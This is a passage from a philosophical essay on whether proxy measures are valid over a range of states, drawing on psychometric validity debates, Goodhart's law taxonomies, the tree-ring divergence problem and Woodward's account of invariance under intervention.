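Even within a fixed context, "variations in the attribute cause variations in the scores" can mean several things. On the strictest reading, which Larroulet Philippi calls *maximalist*, all variations in the attribute, and only those, cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer seems to come close to meeting this standard, because its reading should change whenever the temperature changes and for no other reason.

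No intelligence test could meet this standard. A test has a finite number of questions, so if intelligence varies continuously, some small differences will leave the score unchanged, which violates the "all" part. A medical test that misses a single case of a disease fails in the same way. Motivation, concentration and mood also affect intelligence scores, which violates the "only" part. Even if these influences are unrelated to intelligence and average out over many people, they still cause some of the variation in scores. The philosopher Matthias Michel nevertheless comes close to the maximalist reading by requiring that a valid measure of consciousness not correlate systematically with anything independent of consciousness.

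The loosest reading, the *minimalist* one, requires only that some variations in the attribute cause some of the variations in the scores. This is the most plausible reading of the causal condition, but it counts too many tests as valid. Suppose that intelligence has some effect on income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure. A good survey of holiday travel is then a valid intelligence test, because effects usually pass along a causal chain. The survey would count as valid even if intelligence had very little effect on the answers. In a simple linear chain of four steps, each with a correlation of .5, the correlation between intelligence and the answers would be about .06, and intelligence would account for less than half of one percent of the variation in them.

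The minimalist reading also makes one test valid for many things. Air pollution, room temperature and the calories in pupils' lunches all affect test scores, so a school test would be a valid measure of each. Psychologists don't talk this way, and Larroulet Philippi thinks they are right not to, because the more other causes contribute to the scores, the less one can learn about the attribute from the scores.

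Borsboom accepts that consequence. A gardener can measure the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass they produce, and if someone has mown half the lawn, the height also measures whether the grass was mown. On this view, IQ tests are also valid for dyslexia, motivation and reading ability. Borsboom says that to single out one attribute, researchers must choose a population in which the others don't vary, or block their effects. Borsboom thus leaves the range out of the definition of validity but makes it a condition for using the test properly.

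A further reply to the holiday survey is that validity differs from overall quality, so the survey would be valid but an extremely poor measure. Borsboom also has an independent reason for separating the two. Suppose that intelligence explains more of the variation in scores on one IQ test than on another, but the first test is biased against women, while the second is noisier but unbiased. Borsboom sees no way to say which test is more valid. The remedy is to ask first whether a test measures the attribute at all, a yes-or-no question, and only then how well it does so.

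Larroulet Philippi objects that it is no use separating bad tests that are valid from bad tests that are not, since neither kind supports the conclusions people want to draw. The usage would also be confusing, because critics who call a test invalid often mean that it is biased, and they would have to call it biased but valid instead.

The first objection is slightly overstated. Averaging a hundred readings from a thermometer with random errors gives a better estimate of the temperature, but only if the thermometer responds to temperature at all. So it can be useful to know that a bad instrument is valid in Borsboom's sense, because it may be possible to improve it. But averaging removes only random noise, and much of what influences answers to a holiday survey is neither random nor removable. The reply is therefore consistent, but it makes validity too weak a property to give much reason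 to trust an instrument. Readers who prefer Borsboom's usage can treat the rest of the article's argument as an attack on unconditional quality, as Larroulet Philippi suggests.

### A depression scale and a sleeping pill

If both extremes fail, validity might instead require that the attribute's influence on the scores exceed some fixed level between them. Larroulet Philippi argues that no level is right for every purpose. One example is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a set of seventeen questions about mood, suicidal thoughts, sleep and other things that depression affects.

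Researchers can use a depression scale to find out whether depression is more common in one region than in another if higher scores go with deeper depression in both populations and the scores in each region follow a suitable pattern. The scale does not have to be precise enough to show that one person is twice as depressed as another.

Suppose a company tests a sleeping pill as an antidepressant. A patient scores 22 on the scale before treatment, with 5 of those points from the questions about sleep. The pill removes 4 of those 5 points and does nothing for the depression. The score falls to 18, so the pill appears to relieve depression. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's argument that the scale can make a drug look effective against depression when it only treats a symptom.

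A single threshold would either admit the scale for both the comparison of regions, where it works, and the drug trial, where it misleads, or exclude it from both. Larroulet Philippi infers that the threshold must vary with the purpose, in which case validity is no longer unconditional.

It is less clear that purpose causes the problem here. The comparison of regions could also go wrong, with its purpose unchanged, if people in one region took far more sleeping pills. And the scale might work well in a trial of a drug that has no direct effect on sleep. The sleeping-pill trial changes the set of states. In an untreated population, sleep and depression may move together closely enough for the scale to work, but the pill creates many states in which people sleep well and are still depressed. In this example, purpose matters largely because it determines which states the user of the scale will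 encounter.

### Two tests and no ranking

Someone who wants validity to be unconditional could also drop the threshold. Each instrument would then have a degree of validity regardless of context, and only how much validity is enough would depend on the purpose. If two instruments are alike except that one is accurate to the first decimal place and the other to the fifth, the second is more valid and will serve every purpose that the first one serves.

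This requires that instruments have a single order from worse to better. Larroulet Philippi's counterexample uses two tests for depression. The first is perfectly *sensitive*, so it flags everyone who is depressed, but also some people who are not. The second is perfectly *specific*, so it flags only people who are depressed, but misses some of them.

Suppose 1,000 people take both tests, 100 of them are depressed, and each test scores 80 percent on its weaker side.

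| | Depressed people flagged | Others flagged | Depressed people cleared | Others cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 100 | 180 | 0 | 720 |
| Specific test | 80 | 0 | 20 | 900 |

A doctor who wants to rule out depression should use the sensitive test, because all 720 people it clears are free of depression, while the specific test clears 20 depressed people. A doctor who needs to be certain that a patient is depressed, perhaps before a risky treatment, should use the specific test, because 180 of the 280 people the sensitive test flags are not depressed. Each test is good enough for only one of these purposes, so a single scale of validity would have to rank the sensitive test both above and below the specific one.

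An obvious response is to look for a formula that combines the two properties. Philosophers have worked on measures of causal strength, and one leading candidate, which Ellery Eells proposed, is the probability of the effect given the cause minus its probability without the cause. Here the cause is depression and the effect is a positive result. The first probability is the test's sensitivity, and the second is one minus its specificity, so

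causal strength = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Both tests in the table score 0.8, so the score doesn't help either doctor choose between them. Larroulet Philippi asks why sensitivity and specificity should have equal weight for every purpose, as they do in this formula. The two tests in the table illustrate the point better than the article's own example, which compares a test with 100 percent sensitivity and no specificity, one with the reverse, and one with 50 percent of each. All three have a causal strength of zero and give no information about who is depressed, so none would be better than the others for any purpose.

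Even someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes has to say how common depression is before ranking the tests. Among these 1,000 people, the sensitive test makes 180 mistakes and the specific test makes 20. If 900 of the 1,000 were depressed, the sensitive test would make 20 and the specific test 180.

In this example, unlike that of the sleeping pill, purpose matters independently of the range. The two doctors face the same 1,000 people but disagree about which test is better because they need different things from a test. Under the definition of validity over a range, they share a distribution of states but differ over the criterion. A purpose can therefore fix the range, the criterion, or both.

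Borsboom's biased and noisy IQ tests lead to the same impasse as these two depression tests. Borsboom and Larroulet Philippi agree that the quality of an instrument has several dimensions, with no neutral way to add them up. Borsboom therefore excludes quality from validity to keep validity independent of context, while Larroulet Philippi includes quality and accepts that validity depends on context. Both accept the examples, so the examples can't settle the dispute. The remaining disagreement is largely about what the word "valid" should be used for. People mostly use it to certify that an instrument is fit for some job, so Larroulet Philippi's choice is closer to ordinary usage.

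### Potential and realised validity

Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, propose a compromise of sorts. Like Borsboom, they restrict validity to measurement and define it causally. They then divide it in two. A measurement procedure considered in the abstract has *validity potential*, and the particular scores it produces may have *realised validity*. A SIPS conference talk, *Validity potential versus realised validity* (2025), illustrates the same distinction with personality tests. The test has potential, and the scores researchers collect with it in a study may or may not be valid.

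Under this distinction, someone who calls the frozen mercury thermometer valid and someone who calls its readings invalid are both right. The thermometer can measure temperature, but the readings it gave last night at −45 °C did not. A researcher who cites an old validation study has shown at most that a test has potential, and still needs evidence about the new sample. Higgins and colleagues hope that the distinction will lead researchers to report such evidence more often.

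Realised validity does not avoid the problem of how strong the causal relation must be. On this account, valid measurement requires a causal relation "of sufficient strength" from the attribute to the outcomes, which excludes holiday surveys. But a relation strong enough for comparing two regions may be too weak for judging a drug. Unless a single threshold can be defended against the objections to fixed thresholds, realised validity will have to be specified for a purpose as well as a sample.

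### What the positions imply for proxies

Cronbach and Meehl's successors would agree that no proxy is valid without qualification, though their reasons concern evidence as much as the range of states checked. If validity is a judgement about how well the evidence supports an interpretation, a new study can change it even if the proxy, the goal and the states stay the same. We need a different concept to describe whether a proxy tracks a goal in states where nobody has checked.

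Of these positions, only Borsboom's allows a proxy to be called simply valid, and how much that means depends on how one reads the exception for populations. If the attribute has to affect the scores in only one population, validity needs no further qualification, and a frozen thermometer is valid because it works in summer. This is close to what Higgins and colleagues mean by potential. If the attribute has to affect the scores in the population at hand, a claim of validity must again specify the range over which it holds.

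Neither reading guarantees that the proxy tracks the goal. A glass tube of water meets the causal condition as a thermometer, since temperature affects the volume of water. But water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands, so the tube gives about the same reading at 2 °C as at 6 °C, and between 0 and 4 °C a higher reading means colder water. Similarly, learning presumably still affects scores among drilled pupils, so the school district's test would remain valid in Borsboom's sense throughout the years in which average scores rose and average learning fell. A district that wants to avoid such years needs to know over which states scores track learning.

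Larroulet Philippi's argument supports the relative view most directly, but it is about how to define validity. It doesn't prove that every instrument fails for some purpose. A depression test with perfect sensitivity and specificity in every population would suit both doctors, and they could call it valid without saying what for. Two instruments can also be compared without naming a purpose if one is better in every respect. The argument shows that the definition of validity must allow for a context and a purpose, because most real instruments are good in some respects and bad in others.

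## The argument that the two failures are one

If any judgment of a proxy's validity must specify a range, the superintendent and the critic in the school district may differ only in which schools they have in mind. The argument for this has five steps.

1. The proxy M and the goal G are fixed functions of the state.
2. Optimization pressure only changes how often each state occurs.
3. So the states in which M and G diverge were possible before the pressure, and M and G had the same values there.
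4. A wider check, covering those states, would have found the divergence.
5. So "it broke" and "it was never valid" report the same two functions, and the people who say these things differ only in where they stopped checking.

Step 1 comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions of M and G, and step 2 matches the simplest kind of pressure they describe, a minimum value for the proxy. The school example fits all five steps. Schools that drilled their students had high scores and low learning even before the bonus, and a researcher who visited enough schools in the first year would have found some of them.

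Step 3 includes the word "possible" because in some cases the bad states may never have occurred. Two percent of schools were already drilling their pupils, but residents of Hanoi had little reason to breed rats before French officials offered a bounty for rat tails. A survey of the city before then would probably have found no rat farms, so step 4 sometimes requires checking states that nobody has yet produced.

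### The choice of an initial region

Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In *model insufficiency*, someone learns an approximate relation between proxy and goal from an "initial region" of states, and selection then moves the system to states where the approximation is poor. The true relation is the same everywhere. For example, a machine-learning system might fit a simple curve because the higher-order terms are too small to notice in its data.

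Suppose the proxy is M = x and the goal is G = x − x³/100. For x between 0 and 2, the proxy overstates the goal by at most 0.08, and the correlation between them is above 0.999. The goal peaks at about 3.8, when x is near 5.8, and falls to zero at x = 10. Over the range from 0 to 10, the correlation is only about 0.25. A researcher who first checked the proxy from 0 to 2 would say that an excellent proxy failed when x was pushed higher, while one who first checked it from 0 to 10 would say that it was never much good.

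The other subtype is *change in regime*, where G equals M plus one constant up to some threshold and M plus a different constant above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance, so the measured speed no longer has its old relation to wind damage. A manufacturer that had tested the gauge only in light winds would say that it failed in the storm, while one with a powerful wind tunnel would say that it had never been able to measure storm winds.

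In both subtypes, nothing in M or G determines the initial region, whether that is 0–2 or light winds. This is good evidence for the one-failure argument, because it means that a state is "extremal" only relative to the starting point someone chose.

The subtypes do differ in how much a careful check can reveal. In the polynomial example, the same formula holds inside and outside the initial region, so precise enough measurements between 0 and 2 would expose the cubic term. But checking the wind gauge in light winds, however precisely, doesn't reveal what it does in a storm. Step 4 must therefore mean a check that covers the bad states, not just a more careful check of the good ones.

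A third case, the *ignored shared cause*, suits the argument even better. Suppose a grain buyer judges each farm by its neighbour's crop. The neighbour's crop has no effect on the farm's own, but rainfall affects both. If rainfall has a variance of 1 and each crop adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the two crops correlate at 0.8 across a country with wet and dry districts. Among farms with the same rainfall, they do not correlate at all, so the neighbour's crop becomes useless for judging farms once the buyer settles on a single district where rainfall is uniform.

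Manheim and Garrabrant call a metric of this kind "valid as a proxy for the goal" while the regulator ignores the shared cause, and less valid once there is selection. But the correlation was already 0.8 across the country and zero within a district before the buyer did anything. The metric is a valid proxy over all the country's farms but not over those in one district. The district's farms aren't extreme cases either, since the national figure included them.

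### Interpolation, extrapolation and rare states

*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating between data points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). The comparison helps the one-failure argument, because whether an estimate is an extrapolation depends on where the data lie. In the polynomial example, estimating the value at x = 5 is extrapolation for the researcher who measured 0–2 but interpolation for the one who measured 0–10.

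A bigger sample is not always enough. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a case in which random checking is almost useless. The proxy M and the goal G are correlated normal variables, except that no state can lie further than a fixed distance from the average. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the limit is five standard deviations. The possible states then form a disc, and the state with the highest proxy value is at its edge, where M = 5 and G is only average, at 0.

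A moderate search for high M in this disc also finds high G, but an extremely thorough search ends near the edge, where G is back to average. States near that point are about a quadrillion times rarer than states near the centre. A researcher who sampled at random would almost never see one, but the optimizer finds them because it searches for high M. Steps 1 to 3 hold in this example, but step 4 holds only for a checker who searches for high proxy values as hard as the optimizer does.

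### Tree rings: a failure without an optimizer

If the argument is right, anything that changes which states occur can make a proxy fail in the same way, even without an optimizer. Climate science has a well-studied case. Trees in cold regions often grow denser wood in warm summers. Researchers compare the density of late-summer wood with thermometer readings over a *calibration period*, when both exist, and then use older wood to estimate summer temperatures from before records began. Summer temperature takes the place of the goal here, and wood density is the proxy, but nobody is trying to make the wood denser.

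In *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (1998), Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues made this comparison at hundreds of sites. Averaged over large regions, wood density and summer temperature followed each other closely. In the second half of the twentieth century, however, their decade-to-decade trends diverged, with temperatures rising and density falling. Briffa and colleagues did not know why. Researchers now call this mismatch the *divergence problem* and have proposed many causes, which lead to different conclusions about the proxy.

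**A temperature threshold.** The explanation that best fits the one-failure argument comes from a study of ring width, not density, at a single site in the Yukon. D'Arrigo, Kaufmann and colleagues (2004), in *Thresholds for warming-induced growth decline at elevational tree line*, found that ring width there correlated mostly positively with temperature from 1901 to 1964 and mostly negatively from 1965 to 1999. A straight line fitted to the earlier years predicted rings that were too wide for the later ones. They then fitted a curve to the whole century:

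ring width = a + b₁T + b₂T²

Here T is the average July–August temperature at the nearest long-running weather station. The estimated b₁ was positive and b₂ negative, so growth rises with temperature up to an optimum at T = −b₁/2b₂, estimated at 11.3 °C, and then falls. Few summers before 1965 were warmer than this optimum, but later summers consistently were.

On this account, the trees' response to temperature stayed the same, but warming moved them from the rising side of the curve to the falling side, much as the homework bonus moved schools past five hours. This is model insufficiency, with the change coming from the climate instead of an optimizer. A researcher who had calibrated on hotter summers would not have trusted the straight line.

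The evidence for the curve is weaker than its neat shape suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the optimum runs from 7.0 to 17.6 °C, and the weather station is about 125 km from the site and 900 m lower. A later review, *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007), points out that another correction of the same station's readings shows less warming. If that correction is more accurate, the divergence at the site is considerably weaker and the optimum needs revising. Most of the hot summers came after 1965, so the fitted curve could also partly reflect anything else that slowed growth from about then.

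**Drought.** Other researchers think that trees once short of warmth are now short of water. In their review, D'Arrigo and colleagues compare a combined ring record for Alaska with the weather. The record's correlation with June–July temperature was about 0.5 to 0.6 early in the century and had mostly vanished by the end, while its correlation with summer rainfall rose from slightly negative to between 0.3 and 0.4. Evans (2006) points out more generally that tree rings respond nonlinearly to several climate variables, which is a problem for anyone who calibrates them against one.

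In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, moisture would be an *ignored additional cause*, something that affects the metric without being part of the goal. It only adds noise while it varies as it did during calibration, but when its distribution shifts, the calibration becomes inaccurate. Whether the underlying relation has changed depends on what counts as a state. If a state is a summer temperature, the relation between temperature and growth has changed. But if a state also includes soil moisture, a single relation may have held throughout, and the trees have moved to a drier part of it.

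**Pollution.** Kirdyanov, Krusic and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological and conceptual consequences of Arctic pollution*, argue that industrial haze has reduced the sunlight reaching northern forests and slowed their growth since about 1970. Their model calculates growth in each month as

growth = min(g_T, g_W) × g_E

where g_T is the growth rate that the temperature allows, g_W the rate that moisture allows, and g_E the effect of sunlight. In a cold, damp place with steady sunlight, growth follows temperature. If haze lowers g_E, the same warm summer produces less wood.

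The equation is the same for every year, before and after the haze, although most people would say that the proxy worked until pollution spoiled it. Even this explanation, the one that sounds most like "it broke," becomes a fixed function once the state includes sunlight. The explanation remains uncertain, partly because Kirdyanov and colleagues infer the change in sunlight from another proxy with its own range, the gap between day and night temperatures, which narrows under cloud and haze.

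It's also possible that the trees did nothing unusual and the divergence came from how researchers handled the data. Esper and Frank (2009), in *Divergence pitfalls in tree-ring research*, list ways this can happen by accident. For example, wood density changes as a tree ages, so researchers remove the age trend from each series before averaging. If they fit that trend with a flexible curve, they can remove a century of warming along with it. Calibrating only on early decades can also create a divergence, because it forces the tree and temperature records to agree in those decades and leaves any mismatch to appear later.

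If this is the whole explanation, the wood tracked temperature all along, and the fault was in the index researchers calculated from it. That index never recorded slow trends properly, though it may have tracked changes from one summer to the next very well. The claim "it was never valid" would then be true of the index for slow trends, but not of the wood.

The newest evidence supports data handling as the cause of some of the divergence and drought as the cause of the rest. Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, collected new density records from nine sites from Alaska to Utah and Colorado. The table gives the 1951 to 2020 trend in the mismatch between density, scaled to degrees, and measured maximum temperature. A negative number means that density rose less than temperature did.

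| How the researchers processed the records | Northern sites | Southern sites |
|---|---|---|
| Age curve from the 1998 study, April–September temperature | −1.49 °C | −1.14 °C |
| Newer age curve, April–September temperature | −0.90 °C | −0.38 °C |
| Newer age curve, best season for each site | −0.33 °C | −0.12 °C |

Most of the divergence in trend disappears with better methods. When Kunz and colleagues combined the northern sites into one record, the trend in the mismatch shrank to −0.09 °C. They removed all trends from the data before using it to choose the best seasons, so the closer match in trend does not simply result from picking seasons whose trends matched. The newer age curve is more open to this objection, because its closer fit to the thermometers is part of the case for using it.

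In the south, the year-to-year correlation between density and temperature did weaken from the 1960s, and for part of the 1980s and 1990s the combined southern record had no significant correlation. Over the same decades, the mismatch became increasingly related to drought. Density in the southern trees therefore still follows the slow warming but has partly stopped following the temperature of individual summers, so whether the trees have "diverged" depends on the criterion as well as the years.

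Other northern records show no divergence, including a long series from Siberian pines in Mongolia that respond strongly to recent warmth. D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded in their review that there is probably no single divergence phenomenon with a single cause. This makes it hard to reach one verdict on tree rings, but the case is useful for testing the argument because the rival explanations accept the same thermometer readings while giving different accounts of the trees.

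### Where checking stops and where tracking stops

People use tree rings mainly to estimate temperatures from centuries ago. Suppose a researcher has calibration data ending in 1960 and claims that the rings are also a good guide to medieval summers. If the later divergence between ring widths and temperatures happened because trees grow less above a threshold temperature, unusually hot medieval summers would also have produced narrow rings, and the researcher would mistake them for cool ones. If twentieth-century pollution caused the divergence, the medieval rings are still a good guide. The researcher's checks are the same in both cases, but the range of conditions over which the rings track temperature is different.

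This is a serious problem for step 5. The point where the proxy stops following its target depends on the trees, not on where someone stopped checking. This is again the difference between validity and validation. Saying that the rings "worked until 1960" can be a claim about checking, that nobody had found a problem in the earlier data, or a claim about the trees, that there was no problem in those years.

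Several teams have deliberately narrowed the checked range by leaving the divergent decades out of their calibrations, because including them can make past temperatures look too high. One team studying larches on the Taymyr Peninsula in Siberia ended its calibration in 1970 because later years weakened the fit. This changed the range over which the team compared rings with thermometers, but not the range over which larches respond to warmth.

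The 2007 review describes some evidence about the tracking range in centuries without thermometers. Researchers divided fourteen long ring records into a northern and a southern group. The two groups followed each other reasonably well for most of the past thousand years and separated sharply only after about 1950. This suggests a recent cause, and therefore a longer tracking range than the threshold explanation allows. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there are only fourteen records and the medieval part of them rests on very few trees.

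A defender of the one-failure argument can reply that the tracking range isn't purely a fact about the world, since somebody has to choose a criterion. The southern Rocky Mountain sites show how much the choice matters. But once a researcher has chosen a criterion, say a year-to-year correlation of at least 0.5, where the range ends is a fact about the trees. If two people agree on the criterion but disagree about that point, at most one of them is right.

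Step 5 therefore needs correcting. "It broke" and "it was never valid" can describe the same two functions but differ on whether the states that occurred first lay inside the tracking range, not only on where someone stopped checking. In the school district, scores matched learning at 98 percent of schools before the bonus, and that would be true even if nobody had ever compared the two.

### When the act changes the relation

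The cases so far involve selection, or a climate that moved trees to new states. Causal Goodhart poses a problem for the argument earlier, at step 2. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator who intervenes "changes the state-space" and so makes a new kind of error possible.

They describe three ways this can happen. A regulator can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For instance, if a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests will probably become less correlated, because the teacher has altered one of the causes the scores share. This doesn't necessarily leave the pupils worse off. A regulator can also fix the value of something on the causal path from the goal to the proxy, which makes the two independent. Finally, a regulator can set the proxy directly, as a teacher does by editing grades.

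A proxy can fail without any mistake about the original relation. A wind farm planner might have a perfectly accurate model of wind speeds in a valley, but building many windmills there can alter the wind enough to make the model wrong. A wider survey of the valley before construction would have found no error in the model.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a test for causal cases: they go away if one picks out a world where the proxy is already high, instead of acting to raise it. Suppose that marks match knowledge exactly in every class whose marks nobody has edited. An inspector who looks for a class with an average mark of 90 will find pupils with 90 units of knowledge. A teacher who takes a class with an average of 50 and changes its marks to 90 still has pupils with 50 units. Statisticians can write the difference as

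E[G | M = 90] = 90, but E[G | do(M = 90)] = 50

where "do" indicates that someone set the value by acting. A mark of 90 is well within the range that the inspector checked, so checking a wider range of marks would not have helped.

The obvious reply is that actions belong in the state description. A complete state of a school already includes who marked the test, so it can include whether the teacher changed the marks afterwards. A class with edited marks is then another state, with M = 90 and G = 50, that was always possible. Similarly, the state of a valley can include the number and position of its windmills. M and G are again fixed functions of the state, and the teacher and the builder have only made certain states more common.

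The reply does give a consistent way to describe these cases. Whenever a relation seems to have changed, one can add whatever changed it to the state, just as haze was made a factor in the equation for tree growth. But if someone hits a thermometer with a hammer, the reply also implies that the relation between temperature and readings hasn't changed, because the smashed thermometer was always a possible state in which the two don't match. If the reply is accepted, no observation could count against step 1, so step 1 is a decision about how to describe proxies rather than a discovery about them.

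The reply also makes step 4 much more demanding. A researcher who observes only classes with unedited marks learns nothing about classes with edited ones, however long they watch. To check the bad states, someone would have to experiment by editing some marks, building some windmills, or growing trees in artificial shade. People can choose sensible experiments only if they already suspect which causes matter. "A wider check would have found it" then means little more than that someone who had tried the harmful action would have seen the harm.

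Another problem is that "never valid" would apply to nearly every proxy. If the range includes every action that anyone could take, almost every proxy fails somewhere in it, much as almost no proxy is unhackable over all policies. An exam that tests the right subject but that a teacher could tamper with would then count as "never valid", just like an exam that tests the wrong subject.

### People who respond to the proxy

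Adversarial cases are mixed. In some, another person exploits the proxy by selection alone, and steps 1 and 2 still hold. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an irrelevant quantity that averages zero. Someone with a different goal, G_A, chooses first and keeps only states where G_A × X is high. In those states, G_A and X are either both high or both very low. The regulator then selects for high M_R, which tends to mean high X, and so ends up with states where G_A is high. The other person gets what they want through the regulator's choice, without changing how either proxy works.

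In other cases the person changes something that had been constant. Rat breeding in Hanoi is an example, if nobody bred rats for their tails before the bounty. The description of the state can include rat breeding, with the drawbacks already described, but it must also include the bounty and what residents know about it. Without these it cannot predict what residents will do, because they respond to the use of the proxy.

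*Embedded Agency* raises the possibility that adversaries may hold back until testing is over, a problem that enlarging the state can't fix. Suppose a restaurant cleans its kitchen only when it expects an inspector. Inspection scores then match hygiene on every day that someone inspects, and the kitchen is dirty on all the other days. If the state includes whether the kitchen is being inspected, an expected inspection can't cover the bad states, because it turns them into different ones. Step 4 is therefore false here, not just hard to carry out. Surprise inspections help only as long as the restaurant can't tell when one is coming.

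### What remains of the argument

Steps 1 and 2 hold for cases of pure selection, such as the polynomial, the wind gauge and the grain buyer. For interventions, they hold only if we count actions as part of the state. Someone who claims that a proxy is valid could instead say in advance which variables describe a state. "The relation changed" would then mean that the same described state now goes with a different value of the goal or the proxy. By that standard, pollution changed the relation for a researcher who listed only temperature, but moved the trees to new states for one who also listed sunlight.

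Step 3 follows from the first two if it is about possible states. Step 4 holds where somebody could have produced the bad states and measured the goal in them, so it doesn't cover cases with adversaries who can recognize a check. Step 5 fails even if the other four hold, because the limits of the range where the proxy tracks the goal don't depend on who looked for them.

The surviving part of the argument still counts against a common way of talking about proxies. In a case of pure selection, the district moves its schools to states where the test had never worked, and the test itself does not change. A superintendent who says in such a case that the test "stopped working" when the bonus arrived wrongly suggests that something happened to the test.

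## Which ranges a claim of validity may refer to

If a verdict on a proxy's validity depends on a range of states, someone has to choose that range, and some choices make the verdict worthless. For example, the range might include only the states where the proxy happens to match the goal, or it might include states where nobody has settled what the goal is.

### Hand-picked ranges

Suppose a gambler tosses two fair coins many times. The coins match in about half of the tosses, and in those tosses each coin predicts the other perfectly. The gambler can call one coin a perfectly valid proxy for the other by taking only those tosses as the range. The correlation between the coins is −1 over the remaining tosses and about zero over all the tosses.

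If any subset of states may serve as the range, nearly every proxy is valid somewhere, so calling a proxy valid conveys no information. For example, if a proxy and a goal are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, keeping only the states where they differ by less than 0.5 leaves about 28 percent of the states, with a correlation of 0.92. If the criterion is agreement in ranking, two states are enough. In the invented homework example, one hour gives 9 units of learning and eight hours give 16, so homework ranks that pair of schools correctly. Only a proxy that never ranks two states in the same order as the goal would have no such pair.

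Philosophers of science have the same problem with laws of nature. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, points out that even a purely accidental generalization still holds under some changes. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, they would still be dimes if Mars were somewhere else. Adding a condition can also make a false generalization true. Not everyone speaks English with a southern US accent, but everyone who grows up in the right surroundings does. Woodward uses this example against philosophers who accept a generalization with exceptions as a kind of law if some further condition would remove the exceptions. The objection applies equally to calling a proxy valid because it works on some range.

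### Describing the range without the goal

The gambler chose the tosses by looking at both coins. An obvious remedy is to require a description of the range that doesn't mention the goal. This rule also has a practical reason, since a range doesn't help people who have to measure the goal to find out whether they are in it. A district told that its test is "valid wherever scores match learning" still doesn't know which schools' scores to trust.

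The rule does not require anyone to know exactly where the range ends. Woodward argues that scientists normally state a law and its domain separately, and can use the law while the edges of the domain are vague or unknown. Nineteenth-century physicists explained many things with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism without knowing that the equations fail where quantum effects matter. They only needed to know that the case they were explaining was inside the domain. Likewise, people who use a proxy need evidence about the states they will meet, but they don't need to know the full tracking range.

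A gambler can still get round the rule by listing the tosses by number (the second, the third, the seventh, and so on) without mentioning the other coin. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, from the 1950s, shows how hard it is to make a rule out of the seemingly natural objection that such a list isn't a proper description of a range. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

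Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so it doesn't help to ban "grue" because its definition mentions one. Similarly, a range that is simple to describe in one vocabulary can be an arbitrary list in another, so no rule about the form of a description will exclude every hand-picked range. Goodman's solution was to trust words that people have often used in successful predictions. This rules out the gambler's list, but it makes the choice of range depend partly on the history of a language.

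### Fixing the range in advance

A simpler objection to the gambler's list is that the gambler wrote it after the tosses. The coins have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on ten tosses named beforehand, but after twenty tosses the gambler can usually find about ten on which they agreed. If people have to fix the range before they compare proxy and goal, they will probably not pick one where the two agree only by chance.

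A proxy's intended use is a good way to fix the range, because its users will meet the states which that use involves whether or not the proxy works in them. The Phillips curve, one of Woodward's examples, describes how unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high in many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. A forecaster who estimates unemployment from inflation while government policy stays the same needs that relation to hold only in economies much like the earlier ones. A government that plans to create jobs by raising inflation needs the relation to hold while it carries out that policy and the public reacts.

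The economist Robert Lucas argued that the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, would not hold if a government used it to set policy. Very roughly, inflation lowers unemployment only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a change in relative prices that favours them. Once they expect the inflation, unemployment goes back to where it was. The curve might therefore be useful for forecasting unemployment but not for lowering it.

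The Phillips curve would presumably also fail after a nuclear war or brain surgery on the whole population, but Woodward notes that economists don't consider that a defect. They care whether a relation survives changes in prices and in what people know. Researchers in other sciences care about other changes, partly because of what they have found to be stable in the past. Someone who makes a claim about the curve therefore can't choose freely which failures count against it.

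Fixing the range by the intended use has limits. A district that adopts homework hours to monitor schools that set little homework may later start paying schools for each hour of homework, and it would then need evidence about a different range. Larroulet Philippi's argument that different purposes need different instruments also means that one proxy can have several proper ranges. Even when the range is fixed in advance, a proxy can succeed over it by luck. Two coins will match on both of two tosses chosen in advance one time in four, but such a match doesn't make one coin a reliable guide to the other's next toss.

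### Relations that hold under intervention

One way to tell luck from real dependence is to change one quantity and see whether the other changes. Woodward defines an *intervention* on a quantity X, with respect to another quantity Y, as a process that changes X, affects Y only through X, if at all, and is not correlated with Y's other causes. Suppose falling air pressure causes both low barometer readings and storms. Someone who fixes the barometer's needle at randomly chosen readings is intervening on the reading. The correlation between readings and storms then disappears, because storms never depended on the needle.

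A relation is *invariant* if it would still hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. Its *domain of invariance* is the set of changes under which it would hold. The agreement between the gambler's coins is not invariant, because if the gambler turns over one coin of a matching pair, the other stays as it was and they no longer match. The relation between homework and learning is invariant between zero and four hours of homework. A school that goes from two hours to three raises its learning from 16 to 21, because in the example the extra homework produces the extra learning. The gambler and the researcher who looked only at 0–4 hours both left out the states where the relation fails, but only the researcher found a dependence that someone could use.

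The standard example of a modest but real dependence is an equation for the height of plants. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write it as

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

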